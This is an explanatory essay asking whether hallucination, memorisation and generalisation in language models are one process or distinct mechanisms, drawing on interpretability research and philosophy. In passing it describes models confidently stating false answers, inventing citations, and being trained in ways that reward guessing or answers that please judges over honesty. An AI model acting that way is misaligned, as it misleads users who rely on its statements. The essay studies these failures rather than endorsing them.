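# Are hallucination, memorisation and generalisation distinct mechanisms in language models, or names for one process?

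## How a language model produces text

A large language model is a neural network that takes in a stretch of text and computes a probability for every piece of text that could come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. People say that a chatbot hallucinated when it confidently states something false, memorised a passage when it reproduces it from its training text, and generalised when it solves a problem its training text did not contain. The one-process view is that these words are only labels observers give to the output of a single process. Others point to experiments that separate the behaviours inside the network. Part of the dispute is about the meaning of "mechanism", which can be the loop that picks each word, the objective used to train the network, or the circuits that formed during training, and the answer may differ for each.

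### From text to probabilities

A model works on tokens, which are words or parts of words. Most English tokens are whole words, but text in other languages is split into smaller pieces. For example, Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, count 27 tokens in the twelve-word German title of Einstein's paper on mass and energy. Each model has a fixed list of tokens, called its vocabulary. Kasy (2027), in *Foundations of machine learning*, gives a vocabulary size of about 100,000 for Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI.

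The network is a long series of multiplications and additions, and its weights are the numbers it multiplies by. Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion weights, which its developers set by training it on more than 15 trillion tokens. The weights normally stay fixed after training, so a conversation changes only the text that the network works on and the activity inside it.

To process a prompt, the network turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through its layers. From the final vector at the last position it computes one score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. One such run from input to output is a forward pass. Logits can be any numbers, positive or negative, so a function called softmax turns them into probabilities that add up to 1:

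pᵢ = exp(uᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ)

Here uᵢ is the logit of token i, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Jurafsky and Martin give an example with four possible next words after "So long and thanks for". Logits of 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that" become probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08.

A separate, much simpler step then chooses a token. Always taking the most probable one gives dull, repetitive text. Drawing at random in proportion to the probabilities produces odd tokens too often, because a large vocabulary contains so many unlikely ones. A common compromise is to divide every logit by a number called the temperature before applying softmax. Lower temperatures make the choice less random. At a temperature of 0.5, the probability of "all" rises from 0.44 to 0.59 and "that" falls to 0.02. At 0.1, "all" rises to 0.95.

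The program appends the chosen token to the text and runs the network again on the longer text. It repeats this process, called next-token prediction, until the network produces a special token that marks the end of the response. The input at each step includes the model's earlier output, so a wrong word near the start becomes context for everything after it.

### What training rewards

Developers first train the network on an enormous body of text, a stage they call pretraining. At each position in the text, the network computes its probabilities for the next token, and the training program looks up the token that actually follows. The penalty, known as cross-entropy loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to that token. With natural logarithms, a probability of 0.44 costs 0.82 and a probability of 0.08 costs 2.53. Over a text with T predictions the loss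 is the average:

L = −(1/T) Σₜ log p(wₜ₊₁ | w₁, …, wₜ)

The program then adjusts all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and moves on to more text.

As Kasy notes, the expected value of this cross-entropy loss is lowest when the network's probabilities equal the true frequencies with which tokens follow a given context. The loss therefore rewards matching the text, even where the text is wrong. Suppose a corpus completes "The capital of Australia is" with "Canberra" nine times in ten and with "Sydney" the tenth time. A network that gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.9 and "Sydney" 0.1 has an average loss of 0.33 on that token. A network that gives "Canberra" 0.999 and "Sydney" 0.001 has a higher average loss, 0.69, even though it is more likely to produce the correct answer.

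The raw text doesn't label statements as true or false, as OpenAI explained in *Why language models hallucinate* (2025). The network can still learn much that is true, because much of what people write is true and much of it follows patterns. Spelling mistakes disappear as models grow because spelling is regular, but birthdays are arbitrary, so a model can't use patterns to work out one that the corpus never mentions.

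### Three prompts through one loop

This section uses three example prompts: a famous line of Shakespeare with its last word missing, a sum of two six-digit numbers, and the start of a sentence about the birthday of an obscure organist, invented for this example. The sum has very likely never appeared in the training data, because there are about 810 billion ordered pairs of six-digit numbers. The probabilities below are also invented.

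| Prompt | Most probable next tokens | Text produced | What people would say |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shall I compare thee to a summer's | "day" 0.98, "night" 0.004 | day | It memorised the line |
| 482317 + 269458 = | "751" 0.90, "741" 0.04 | 751775 | It generalised |
| The organist Odile Varnham was born on | "March" 0.11, "June" 0.10 | March 14 | It hallucinated |

For each prompt, the program runs a forward pass, applies softmax, draws a token, appends it and repeats. For the verse it draws "day". For the sum it draws "751" and then, with "751" in the text, "775", which has a probability of 0.85. For the birthday it draws "March" and then "14", which has a probability of 0.05. No step checks whether the line is in the corpus, whether the sum is right or whether Varnham exists.

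Running the same prompts again would sometimes change the labels. The correct sum has a probability of 0.90 × 0.85, or about 0.77, so the model would give a wrong total in nearly a quarter of runs, and those answers would not be called generalisation. Suppose Varnham's real birthday is October 2, and the model assigns a probability of 0.07 to "October" and then 0.03 to "2". About one run in 500 would produce the true date by luck, from the same weights and probabilities that produced March 14.

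*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reports a real example of the birthday case. The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the correct date is in autumn.

So the sampling procedure is the same for all three prompts. But the example doesn't show how the network arrived at a probability of 0.98 for "day" or 0.90 for "751". The network might have retrieved a stored line for the first and used a method of adding for the second, or it might have used the same kind of computation for both. To find out, researchers have to look inside the forward pass.

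### Inside the forward pass

Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks built from a stack of similar blocks. Jurafsky and Martin give a range of 12 to 96 or more blocks, each with an attention layer and a feed-forward layer.

Attention moves information between positions in the text. In "The chicken didn't cross the road because it was too tired", "it" means the chicken, but if "tired" were "wide", "it" would mean the road. To link such words, the network computes a "query" vector for the current position, and a "key" and a "value" vector for that position and each earlier one. It compares the query with every key, turns the scores into weights with softmax, and adds up the values using those weights. Each layer has many of these attention units, called heads, and different heads can track different relations.

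The feed-forward layer processes each position separately. It multiplies the position's vector by one table of weights, applies a simple function to the result (the original design set negative numbers to zero), and multiplies by a second table.

Each layer adds its result to a running vector at each token's position. The value of this vector at a given layer is called a hidden state, and in the original transformer it had 512 numbers. The hidden state mostly represents the current token in early layers but usually represents the next token in late layers, because the model computes its prediction from the final hidden state.

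A circuit is a subset of these components that together carry out an identifiable computation. Researchers test for a circuit, or for the information it would need, in two main ways. They can train a probe, a small classifier, to predict some property from hidden states, such as whether a statement is true. If the probe succeeds on new examples, the hidden states carry information about that property, though the network may not use it. To test whether it does, researchers switch off or replace a component's activity partway through a forward pass, let the rest of the pass run, and see whether the output changes. Minneker (2026), in *Interpretability*, makes the same distinction between representational evidence from probes and causal evidence from interventions.

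*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes an intervention by Anthropic researchers on the model Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The researchers found a group of features (patterns of activity that often stand for a recognisable concept) for Texas on a path from Dallas to Austin inside the network. They suppressed these features and activated features for California taken from a similar prompt about Oakland. The model then answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the network uses an intermediate step to reach the answer, though the researchers also found a more direct path from Dallas to Austin working alongside it.

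The same team found that a model producing one token at a time can still prepare for later ones. When the model wrote a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", features for "rabbit" were active at the line break, before it had produced any word of the second line. Changing those features changed the final word. The team found such planned words in about half the poems they examined.

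These are selected successes. Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try. The method also analyses a simplified copy of the network, so they check its results by intervening on the original.

### From text predictor to assistant

Pretraining alone produces a base model, which continues the text it is given and often doesn't answer the question or request in it. When OpenAI's researchers asked an early GPT model to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, it responded with another request, to explain the theory of gravity to a six-year-old. That is a reasonable continuation of a page that lists such requests, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know about the moon landing.

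Post-training turns a base model into an assistant, usually in several stages. In instruction tuning, developers train the model on instructions paired with good responses, using the same cross-entropy loss but counting only the response tokens. In preference tuning, people or other models compare two responses, and training makes the preferred one more probable, which rewards whatever the judges like. Jurafsky and Martin reproduce one pair in which the preferred response claims that Americans call all processed, bottled foods "smoothies", and another in which the rejected response is an admission of not knowing what malaria is.

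Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards departs further from text prediction. The model generates its own attempts at a task, such as a mathematics problem, and a program checks the results. Training then makes the tokens of successful attempts more probable, even if those attempts don't exist in any corpus. As McGoldrick (2026) explains in *Stop Thinking of LLMs as Next-Token Predictors*, pretraining makes a token more likely because it appeared in the data, whereas reinforcement learning makes it more likely because the sequence containing it earned a high reward.

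Olmo 3 went through all of these stages. Its developers trained the base model on about 6 trillion tokens, then used demonstrations, preference pairs and verifiable tasks. Kasy stresses that every stage sets the weights of the same next-token model. Post-training therefore keeps the sampling loop but changes the objective, which affects what the probabilities mean. A base model's probabilities are estimates of how text continues, and they are often well calibrated, meaning that about 70% of the answers to which it gives a probability of 70% are correct. Kalai and colleagues reproduce results showing that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards.

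Written reasoning changes how much computation goes into an answer. Assistants now often write out intermediate steps before they reply, and each step becomes input for later forward passes. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten trials it answered 2 or 3. The task is difficult partly because the model receives the word as a few multi-letter tokens. DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason in writing, spelled the word out letter by letter and correctly answered 1. An assistant given the six-digit sum could similarly write out the addition column by column, or it could call a calculator.

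Search tools bring in text from outside the weights. The model produces a search request as ordinary tokens, and a surrounding program runs the search and adds the results to the context for the next forward pass. Jurafsky and Martin show such a system looking up the software Front Row, finding no page under that name, and trying again with a more exact title.

An assistant of 2026 asked for Odile Varnham's birthday might read the date off a web page, in which case its answer depends on the page as well as on its weights. If the page is wrong, the assistant will give a false date that its source supports. If the search finds nothing, post-training strongly influences whether the assistant abstains, by saying that it does not know, or gives a date anyway.

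## The argument that all output comes from one process

In December 2023 Andrej Karpathy, then a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that large language models (LLMs) are "dream machines" and that, in some sense, "hallucination is all LLMs do" (quoted in Simon Willison's Weblog, 2023). In his account, a prompt starts a dream, and the model continues it from a hazy recollection of its training documents. The result is useful most of the time, and people call it hallucination only when they consider it factually wrong.

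The Decoder's *Here is an interesting take on LLM hallucinations by Andrej Karpathy* describes a post that puts language models and search engines at opposite ends of a scale. A model is "100% dreaming" and has a hallucination problem, while a search engine does no dreaming and can't produce anything new. Karpathy also distinguished the bare model from the assistants that companies build on it, where hallucination can be a real problem. The remedies he listed include looking up documents, comparing several answers to one question, and reading the model's uncertainty from its internal activity.

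Later versions of the argument tend to drop the qualifier "in some sense". Fowler (2025), in *Some thoughts on LLMs and Software Development*, reports the view of a former colleague, Rebecca Parsons, that an LLM produces only hallucinations, some of which we find useful. He advises asking an LLM the same question more than once, and at least three times if the answer is a number. Glassner's *Chatbots Hallucinate Everything, Always* likens saying that a chatbot sometimes makes things up to saying that a person who eats only pancakes sometimes eats pancakes. The blogger jcuenod (2025) argues that a person describing a real beach holiday and an imaginary holiday on the moon would remember the first and make up the second, but an LLM would produce both accounts by precisely the same process.

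Two versions of the argument make stronger claims. In *Humans versus Machines*, Marcus says that the process that lets LLMs generalise also creates hallucinations. The software consultancy Scott Logic says that the case where a model hallucinates and the case where it doesn't are "causally indistinguishable".

### The argument in four premises

None of these writers sets out a formal argument, but their claims fit together into one:

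1. Every token comes from the same operation.
2. Nothing in that operation refers to truth or to membership in the training set.
3. The labels "hallucination", "memorisation" and "generalisation" come from comparing the output with something outside the model.
4. Labels assigned that way do not name mechanisms.

Therefore the three words name no mechanisms.

Karpathy's post contains premises 1 and 3, and Glassner and Scott Logic add premise 2. Premise 4 usually goes unstated, though the conclusion depends on it. Premises 3 and 4 are enough to establish the conclusion, and premises 1 and 2 make them plausible. If every token comes from one operation that doesn't check whether its output is true, it is hard to see where the labels could come from except outside, or what separate mechanisms they could name. Refuting premise 1 therefore weakens the case for the conclusion, but a critic has to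 reject premise 3 or 4 to block it.

### Does every token come from the same operation?

For the sampling loop, yes, as the three example prompts showed.

Pretraining and post-training have different objectives, and every token reflects the whole mixture. But no objective runs when the model answers a question, and a shared training history doesn't imply that all the model's outputs are produced in the same way. For example, *When Do Hallucinations Arise?* (2026), a theoretical study of networks trained only to predict the next token, attributes their reasoning errors to two mechanisms. Memorised paths dominate early in training, and frequent chains of steps collapse into shortcuts later.

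Premise 1 doesn't settle which circuits a model has learned, just as a computer's instruction cycle doesn't settle how a program gets its answer. A laptop's processor runs every program by repeatedly fetching an instruction from memory, decoding it and carrying it out. Two programs could both print the sum of 482317 and 269458, one by looking up the answer in a stored table and the other by adding column by column. They would share the instruction cycle and the output, but deleting the table would make only the first program fail.

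The comparison with a processor shows that one operation can run different methods, but not that a language model contains different methods. Programmers write separate programs, whereas training puts all of a network's abilities into one set of weights, and the same weights may serve many abilities.

The same gap weakens explanations based on architecture. *How Large Language Models are Designed to Hallucinate* (2025) traces hallucination to the transformer, which produces coherent language without access to the world. That may well explain why false answers are possible. But the transformer also produces correct answers, so its architecture can't explain why one prompt gets a true answer and another a false one.

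Scott Logic addresses causes directly, arguing that false answers are uncommon but normal, like rolling six sixes in a row. Nothing has gone wrong when that happens, since nothing in a die prevents it. If a picture falls off the wall, however, something must have gone wrong, since a picture hook is a mechanism for holding pictures up.

This argument holds for repeated runs of one prompt. In the addition example, the network computes the same forward pass whether the first token sampled is right or wrong. Only the random draw differs, so no mechanism inside the network separates the two outcomes.

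But unlike a die, which has the same odds on every roll, a language model computes new odds for every prompt. The probability of "day" after the line of Shakespeare was far higher than that of "March" after the organist's name. Nobody can tell from the loop whether the network produced that difference with two methods or with one that had more information to use in the first case.

### Does anything in the operation refer to truth?

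Nothing in the sampling loop checks the model's output against an external perception. For this reason, Bown proposes in *"Hallucinating" AIs Sound Creative, but Let's Not Celebrate Being Wrong* that everything GPT does is a hallucination. Bown was writing shortly before OpenAI added web search to its chatbot, and allowed that search might sharply reduce the false information people receive. But search is a feature of the assistant, and the underlying model still draws its tokens the same way as before.

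Training is harder to describe as indifferent to truth, because some of it uses verifiable rewards, which depend on whether the answer is correct. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) fairly argues that reinforcement learning from human feedback, a form of preference tuning, gives a model no incentive to produce factual output and may even reinforce misleading answers that please the judges. This criticism doesn't apply to training with verifiable rewards.

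*Worth Reading* (2026) summarises the account of the writer Scott Alexander, who prefers to call false answers "shameless guesses" because, he argues, training rewards correct answers and doesn't penalise wrong ones. He is also criticising models, but his account contradicts premise 2 as a claim about training, because a reward for correct answers depends on whether the answers are true.

Rewarding a model for correctness may have little effect on any given answer. For example, rewards for correct sums might not make it more accurate about birthdays. The reward could also just shift the model's probabilities without adding a step that checks them.

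The computation during the forward pass matters more. A network's output can depend on something that correlates with the truth, even if the network never checks the truth. People can read the temperature from a thermometer because the height of its mercury depends on the temperature. Similarly, a network's activity might differ between names that were common in its training data and names that were rare or absent. Post-training could then connect the activity for unfamiliar names to "I don't know". The network still wouldn't check any fact about Odile Varnham, but its response would depend on how likely it was to answer correctly.

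There is some evidence for dependence of this kind. Many base models are well calibrated, and *From Noise to Narrative* (2025) found that activity inside a small model, Gemma 2B-IT, predicted how much unsupported material its summaries would contain. Karpathy's own list of remedies includes reading uncertainty from a network's activity, which would work only if the activity carried information about that uncertainty.

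Premise 2 is true if it means that the loop contains no check, but that reading is too weak to support the conclusion, because people can achieve a great deal of reliability using indirect signs of truth. The stronger reading, that nothing in the network varies with truth, is doubtful.

The strong reading also doesn't explain why most of what the models produce is true. KMWorld's *On Chat AI and BS* raises this question after likening an LLM to someone who constantly hallucinates oases in the desert, except that sometimes an oasis is there. If a traveller were right about oases nine times in ten, people would look for an explanation, such as a map or a sense of smell.

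### Identical networks and different facts

A thought experiment gives the best support for premise 3, that the labels come from outside. It supposes two worlds that are identical except that Odile Varnham was born on October 2 in the first and on March 14 in the second. No training document in either world mentions her birthday, so the networks trained in the two worlds have identical weights. When someone in each world asks for her birthday, the random draws also match, and both networks produce "March 14". This answer is a hallucination in the first world and true by luck in the second.

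*On Being Internally the Same* borrows the philosopher Timothy Williamson's distinction between narrow and broad conditions. A condition is narrow if, whenever two agents are internally the same, it holds for both or for neither. Any other condition is broad. Producing a false sentence is a broad condition, because the two networks are internally the same and only one of them does it. So researchers can't always tell from a network's weights and activity alone whether a sentence is false, however well they understand the network.

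Memorisation and generalisation are broad too. Suppose a network's weights are set at random and happen to match those of a model that learned Shakespeare's sonnets. The random network completes "summer's" with "day", as the trained one does, but it has memorised nothing, because memorisation is dependence on training examples and it had none. Whether a correct sum counts as generalisation likewise depends on whether that sum was in the training data, and two networks could in principle have the same weights but different training data.

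Premise 3 therefore holds for all three words. Does it follow that they name no mechanisms, as premise 4 would have it?

In the 1987 paper *Knowing One's Own Mind*, the philosopher Donald Davidson defended the idea that thoughts can be states of a person even when we identify them by things outside the person. He used sunburn as an example. A burn counts as sunburn only if the sun caused it, so a lamp could leave the skin in exactly the same state without the burn being sunburn. Sunburn is still a condition of the skin, even though the word also refers to the sun.

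Sunburn is a counterexample to premise 4 as a general rule. The label depends on an outside fact, whether the sun caused the burn, but the burns it picks out still share a mechanism, in which ultraviolet light damages cells and the skin becomes inflamed. Sunburnt skin may match lamp-burnt skin, but it differs from unburnt skin.

The sunburn example only partly supports the opposing view, because sunburn and lamp burn share a mechanism in the skin. The "sun" in "sunburn" refers to the source of the burn. Perhaps hallucination is likewise one result of a broader mechanism, such as guessing, which also produces true statements by luck.

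Memorisation fits the sunburn model better than hallucination does, because its definition includes a cause. A false date is false because it doesn't match Varnham's birthday, and her birthday needn't have had any influence on it. A clock is a closer comparison. At three o'clock a stopped clock and a working clock may both show three, so you can't tell how either clock works from the fact that this one reading is correct. Over a whole day, only the working clock stays correct, because its wheels turn.

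A single correct birthday could be luck. But if a model gave the right answer for 99 capitals in 100 and only one obscure birthday in 300, the pattern would need an explanation. One possible explanation is that the network processes both in the same way, but the corpus repeats capitals and seldom mentions obscure birthdays. Another is that the network does something different when it has no stored answer to retrieve.

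### Labels that depend on the world and labels that depend on us

The identical networks show that the label "hallucination" is relational, meaning that it depends on how an output relates to the world or to its history. The one-process view often goes further and describes hallucination as a label that observers give. That would make it depend on people's interests or attitudes, which the identical networks don't establish.

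In *The Construction of Social Reality* (1995), the philosopher John Searle gives a rough test for the difference, which is whether the feature could exist if there had never been any conscious beings. Without them, an object could still be a stone but not a paperweight. Searle calls features that could exist without conscious beings intrinsic, and they include relations. For example, the moon's causing the tides is intrinsic on his account, although it involves both the moon and the sea.

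The test needs care with language models, because without conscious beings there would be no text to train them on. A fairer version is whether the property would change if people's attitudes changed and everything else stayed the same.

| Statement about an output | What it depends on | Would a change in attitudes alone alter it? |
|---|---|---|
| It is false | The facts, given what the words mean | No |
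| It depends on a particular training passage | How training shaped the weights | No |
| It is correct and was not in the training data | The facts and the training data | No |
| It is a malfunction | What people want the model for | Yes |

The phrase "given what the words mean" matters in the first row because the people who use a language determine what its words mean. Once those meanings are set, nobody's opinion can make March 14 Varnham's birthday.

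The last row is observer-relative because functions are observer-relative. Searle argues that the heart's pumping of blood is an intrinsic fact, but that calling pumping its function adds that we value survival. If people valued thumping noises most, the noisiest heart would be the best. By the same reasoning, a false birthday is a malfunction in a reference tool but might be what a novelist asked for. LIMSWiki's *Hallucination (artificial intelligence)* records a proposal by Emily Bender and Nanna Inie to replace "hallucination" with "undesirable output". Their term is explicitly observer-relative, since the same sentence can be desirable to one person and undesirable to another.

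An observer-relative label also need not be arbitrary. Searle holds that it is objectively true that a certain object is a screwdriver, even though it is one only because people made it or use it as one. Screwdrivers also work by a mechanism. *Artefacts and Collective Intentionality* objects that Searle's claim about artefacts looks false or trivial, partly because a screwdriver does cause the screw to turn. So even if all three labels were observer-relative, premise 4 would need a further argument.

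Using Searle to support the one-process view also creates a problem for that view, because Searle counts computation itself as observer-relative. On his account, the chips in a data centre have voltages and currents, which we interpret as numbers, tokens and probabilities. If observer-relative labels can't name mechanisms, then "next-token prediction" can't name one any more than "hallucination", "memorisation" or "generalisation" can.

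### Can good and bad cases differ in kind?

Philosophers of perception have argued for decades over a similar question about human hallucination. Suppose you see a bar stool, and on another occasion you hallucinate one and can't tell the difference. The natural view is that you have the same kind of experience both times, but only the first is properly connected to a stool. Disjunctivists reject this view. Many of them hold that when you see a stool, the stool itself is part of your experience, which it can't be when no stool is there (*The Disjunctive Theory of Perception*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2009).

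The name comes from J. M. Hinton's analysis of sentences such as "I seem to see a flash of light". Hinton took this to mean that either I see a flash or I have the illusion of one. On his reading, the sentence doesn't report anything else that the two cases share.

A defender of the labels could say something similar about language models. When a model correctly gives Canberra as the capital of Australia, its answer traces back through the training text to people who knew the fact. The date it gives for Varnham has no such connection to her. On this view, the two outputs differ in kind even if the computations behind them are alike.

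The same inner process can produce things of different kinds. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disjunctivism* gives a good example, adapted from Fred Dretske. If forgers built a perfect copy of the machine that prints a country's banknotes, their notes would still be counterfeit.

The main objection supposes that a hallucination involves exactly the same brain activity as seeing a stool. That activity is enough to explain why the hallucination seems like a stool. The same activity is present when you really see a stool, so it should be enough to explain why that experience seems like a stool too. The stool's role in the experience is then not needed to explain how it seems. Philosophers say that the common factor (the brain activity) "screens off" the special one (the stool's role).

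M. G. F. Martin replies that a common property sometimes gets its importance from a special one. An unattended bag at an airport causes a security alert whether or not it contains a bomb, but only because some unattended bags do contain bombs. Bombs therefore still help explain the alert. Moran instead denies that the kind of experience involved in hallucinating also occurs when we perceive, and appeals to causal conditions that only hallucination meets. Fish (2017) notes in *Disjunctivism* that opponents also think disjunctivism conflicts with the psychology of vision.

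For language models, the objection stops a disjunctivist from using the good case's link to the facts as evidence for a separate mechanism. If two forward passes really were the same, that would explain why they gave the same probabilities, and the truth of one sentence would add nothing to the explanation. The objection doesn't rule out a milder position, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to Paul Snowdon, that one basic sort of inner experience might have a different significance for knowledge in different cases. The banknotes are different in kind because one set is legal tender, although nobody could learn that by examining the press. Similarly, an answer that goes back to a reliable record may deserve trust that a lucky guess doesn't.

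### When do two behaviours share a mechanism?

The argument's conclusion is about mechanisms, so it matters what counts as one. Machamer, Darden and Craver (2000), in *Thinking about Mechanisms*, define mechanisms as "entities and activities organized such that they are productive of regular changes" from a starting state to a final one. Their examples come from biology. In one, a nerve cell releases molecules that drift across a gap, bind to receptors on a second cell and change its voltage. They distinguish mechanisms by their parts, what the parts do, how the process starts and finishes, and the functional roles involved.

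The sampling loop meets this definition. Its parts are the network and the sampler, and it starts with a text and ends with that text plus one token. A circuit inside the network could also meet it, with attention heads as parts and copying or adding as activities. So a model can have one mechanism at the scale of the loop and several at the scale of circuits, just as a nerve cell's signalling is one mechanism with others inside it.

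Every multiplication and addition in the network is on record, so a defender of the one-process view might correctly answer that the account of the loop leaves nothing out. But at that level of detail, almost all computations look alike.

The neuroscientist David Marr dealt with this problem in his 1982 book *Vision* by separating three levels of explanation for a device. The computational level is what the device computes and why. The algorithmic level is how it represents the inputs and what steps it takes. The implementation level is the physical machinery. Marr's example was a cash register, which computes addition. It may represent numbers as decimal digits and carry from column to column, and its machinery may be cogs or electronics.

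The two addition programs from earlier compute the same answer on the same chip but differ at the algorithmic level. For a language model, the one-process view is right about implementation, because reciting verse, adding numbers and guessing birthdays all run on the same hardware. It is also right about the computational level if the description is broad enough, since "assign probabilities to the next token" covers everything the network does. But the three tasks could still use different algorithms, and being the same at the other two levels doesn't settle whether they do.

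Some of the disagreement may never go away. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* observes that philosophers of mechanism have mostly avoided strict necessary and sufficient conditions for what counts as a mechanism. Craver's *Mechanisms and natural kinds* (2009) went further, arguing that convention partly determines whether two mechanisms are of the same type and where one ends and another begins. Two circuits that share half their components could then count as two mechanisms for one purpose and one for another, though the effect of switching off a component would be the same either way.

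Neuropsychologists have long used that kind of evidence. Some of Paul Broca's patients in the nineteenth century could hardly speak but understood speech. Carl Wernicke's patients spoke fluently, but their speech was jumbled and they had trouble understanding others. Hans-Lukas Teuber introduced the term "double dissociation" in 1955 for this pattern, in which one kind of damage affects one ability and not another, and a different kind of damage does the reverse.

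It is important to test for the reverse effect too. Suppose researchers switch off some attention heads in a model and its success at reciting verse falls from 95% to 20%, while its arithmetic stays at 90%. Recitation and arithmetic might use separate parts, or they might use the same parts, with recitation needing more of them intact. If switching off a second set of components then cuts arithmetic to 15% and leaves recitation at 95%, the shared-parts explanation fails, because neither task is more fragile overall.

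Even a clean double dissociation can show only that two behaviours need different components, not that they use different methods. Cutting a piano's bass strings stops it playing low melodies, and cutting its treble strings stops it playing high ones, but it plays both kinds of melody by striking strings with hammers. To show that two behaviours use different methods, researchers also have to find out what the components do.

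Hallucination is harder to test for than recitation or arithmetic, because it isn't a skill that a model can lose. Damaging a model's store of facts would make it give more false answers, but this would show only that the model uses those facts to answer correctly. Stronger evidence of a separate mechanism would be finding some components that affect whether the model answers or abstains without changing its stored facts, and others that hold the facts without affecting abstention.

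The example of the two worlds with different birthdays shows that the labels can't perfectly match anything inside a network, but the two could still correlate strongly. To test this, researchers can collect thousands of outputs and sort them into hallucinated, memorised and generalised by comparing them with the facts and the training data. They can then check whether the three kinds usually come from different activity in the network, and whether changing that activity changes which kind of output appears.

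## What makes an output a hallucination

Machine translation researchers used the word "hallucination" before ChatGPT appeared in 2022. According to *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026), it first meant a translation unrelated to the source sentence. Summarisation researchers then used it for any part of a summary that the original document didn't support, even if that part was true. They distinguish intrinsic hallucinations, which contradict the document, from extrinsic ones, which the document neither supports nor contradicts.

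A chatbot often answers without a source document, so people began to check its answers against facts about the world. By 2025 OpenAI was defining hallucinations as cases where a model "confidently generates an answer that isn't true", which Wyatt quotes in the talk *Output first*. Work on agents, which are models that act as well as write, has since extended the word to actions, such as trying to click a button that isn't on a web page.

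Current usage usually covers both of the older senses. A hallucination is a plausible, confidently stated output that is false or that a stated reference doesn't support. An output can meet one of these conditions without the other, and researchers have also proposed comparing outputs with other things.

### What to compare the output with

The simplest test, and probably the one most users have in mind, is whether an answer is true. By this test, if a model says the organist Odile Varnham was born on March 14, the date is a hallucination if she was born on any other day. A second test, suited to summaries and search results, is whether a supplied source supports the answer. An answer can pass this test even if the source is wrong.

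Some researchers judge outputs against the training data. Liu and colleagues give the example of HalluLens, a set of benchmarks (standard tests for models) that measures extrinsic hallucination against the text a model learned from. If every claim had to appear in that text, even the correct answer to the six-digit sum would be a hallucination. The definition therefore has to allow claims that follow from the training data, and anyone who uses it must decide what follows. Another benchmark, HALoGEN, avoids this difficulty by using outside tools and databases to find false statements. It uses the training data only to sort the errors by whether the model could have learned them there.

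Another definition compares the output with the model's own state, so that a model hallucinates when it confidently asserts something that its internal state gives it little reason to prefer. In the birthday example, the model gave March 14 a probability of 0.11 × 0.05, or about 1 in 180, and then stated it as a fact. Kalai and colleagues' account is close to this definition, because they blame hallucination on tests and training that reward guessing over admitting ignorance. The probabilities have to be for answers rather than wordings, since a model might put nearly all its probability on one date but split it between writing the day first and writing the month first.

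### Five hard cases

Most false answers count as hallucinations on several of these definitions at once. The following cases, which are invented, separate them:

- **Lucky guess.** A user asks for Varnham's birthday with no source. The model guesses October 2, which is correct.
- **Copied error.** A user supplies a biography that wrongly gives the birthday as June 3. The model repeats June 3 in its summary.
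- **Requested fiction.** A user asks for a story about Varnham, and the model writes that she was born at sea.
- **Outdated fact.** A model trained on old text answers that Pluto is the ninth planet. Astronomers reclassified Pluto as a dwarf planet in 2006.
- **Invented citation.** The model correctly answers that Canberra is the capital of Australia, and cites a history book that doesn't exist.

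| Case | False of the world? | Unsupported by a supplied source? | Unsupported by the training data? | Unsupported by the model's own state? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lucky guess | No | No source to check | Yes | Yes |
| Copied error | Yes | No | Yes, unless the data contain the same error | No, if the model is sure of what it read |
| Requested fiction | Only if taken as fact | No source to check | Only if taken as fact | Only if taken as fact |
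| Outdated fact | Yes | No source to check | No | No, if the model is sure |
| Invented citation | Yes, the citation | No source to check | Yes, the citation | Yes, if the model guessed the title |

Comparing outputs with the world and comparing them with the model's state give different results for three of the five cases. The comparison with the world puts October 2 and March 14 in different classes, although they differ only because of the random draw. It also groups March 14 with the copied error and the claim about Pluto, although the model guessed the date, read the error and learned the claim about Pluto from old text. Researchers who looked for a single mechanism behind all false outputs would therefore probably find several.

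Defining hallucination by comparing the output with the model's state groups guesses together whether they are right or wrong, so this definition is more likely to match something inside the network. However, it excludes some errors that matter to users, such as a wrong answer about the planets in which the model had high confidence.

### Naming a reference world

Liu and colleagues argue that the existing definitions share one structure and differ in what they treat as true. They ask anyone who uses the word to specify:

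- a reference world W, which holds whatever counts as true for the task and could be a document, a database or a chess position (formally, W consists of possible states, possible histories of the interaction, and rules for which combinations can occur)
- a view V, which is the part of W that the model can see
- a conflict policy P, which decides which source wins when two disagree
- the set C(y) of separate claims in the output y

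A truth function T marks each claim c, given the input x, as true, false or unknown. The definition is then:

y hallucinates with respect to (W, P) if and only if T(x, c) = false for at least one c in C(y)

In one of their examples, an article reports that a company's revenue was $2.1 billion, below the $2.3 billion analysts expected, but a model writes in its summary that the company beat expectations. The article is the reference world, and the claim is false in it. In another example, a model names Haruki Murakami as the winner of the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature, which went to Jon Fosse. The model has no access to the reference world here, but its answer is still false in it.

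The framework settles disagreements that come from unstated assumptions. Suppose a prompt says that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street, and a model asked for his address replies that he is fictional and has none. A researcher who studies summarisation might call this a hallucination because it contradicts the prompt, while one who studies general knowledge might not, because it is true in the real world. Naming the reference world each of them is using would resolve most of their disagreement.

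It also gives clear answers for most of the hard cases. The lucky guess is not a hallucination, because the claim is true. The invented citation is a hallucination if it is listed among the claims, because one false claim is enough. Requested fiction is not, because C(y) contains only factual assertions. The copied error counts as a hallucination only if the real world takes priority over the biography. The Pluto case depends on the date of the reference, and Liu and colleagues recommend using a fixed version, such as a snapshot of Wikipedia.

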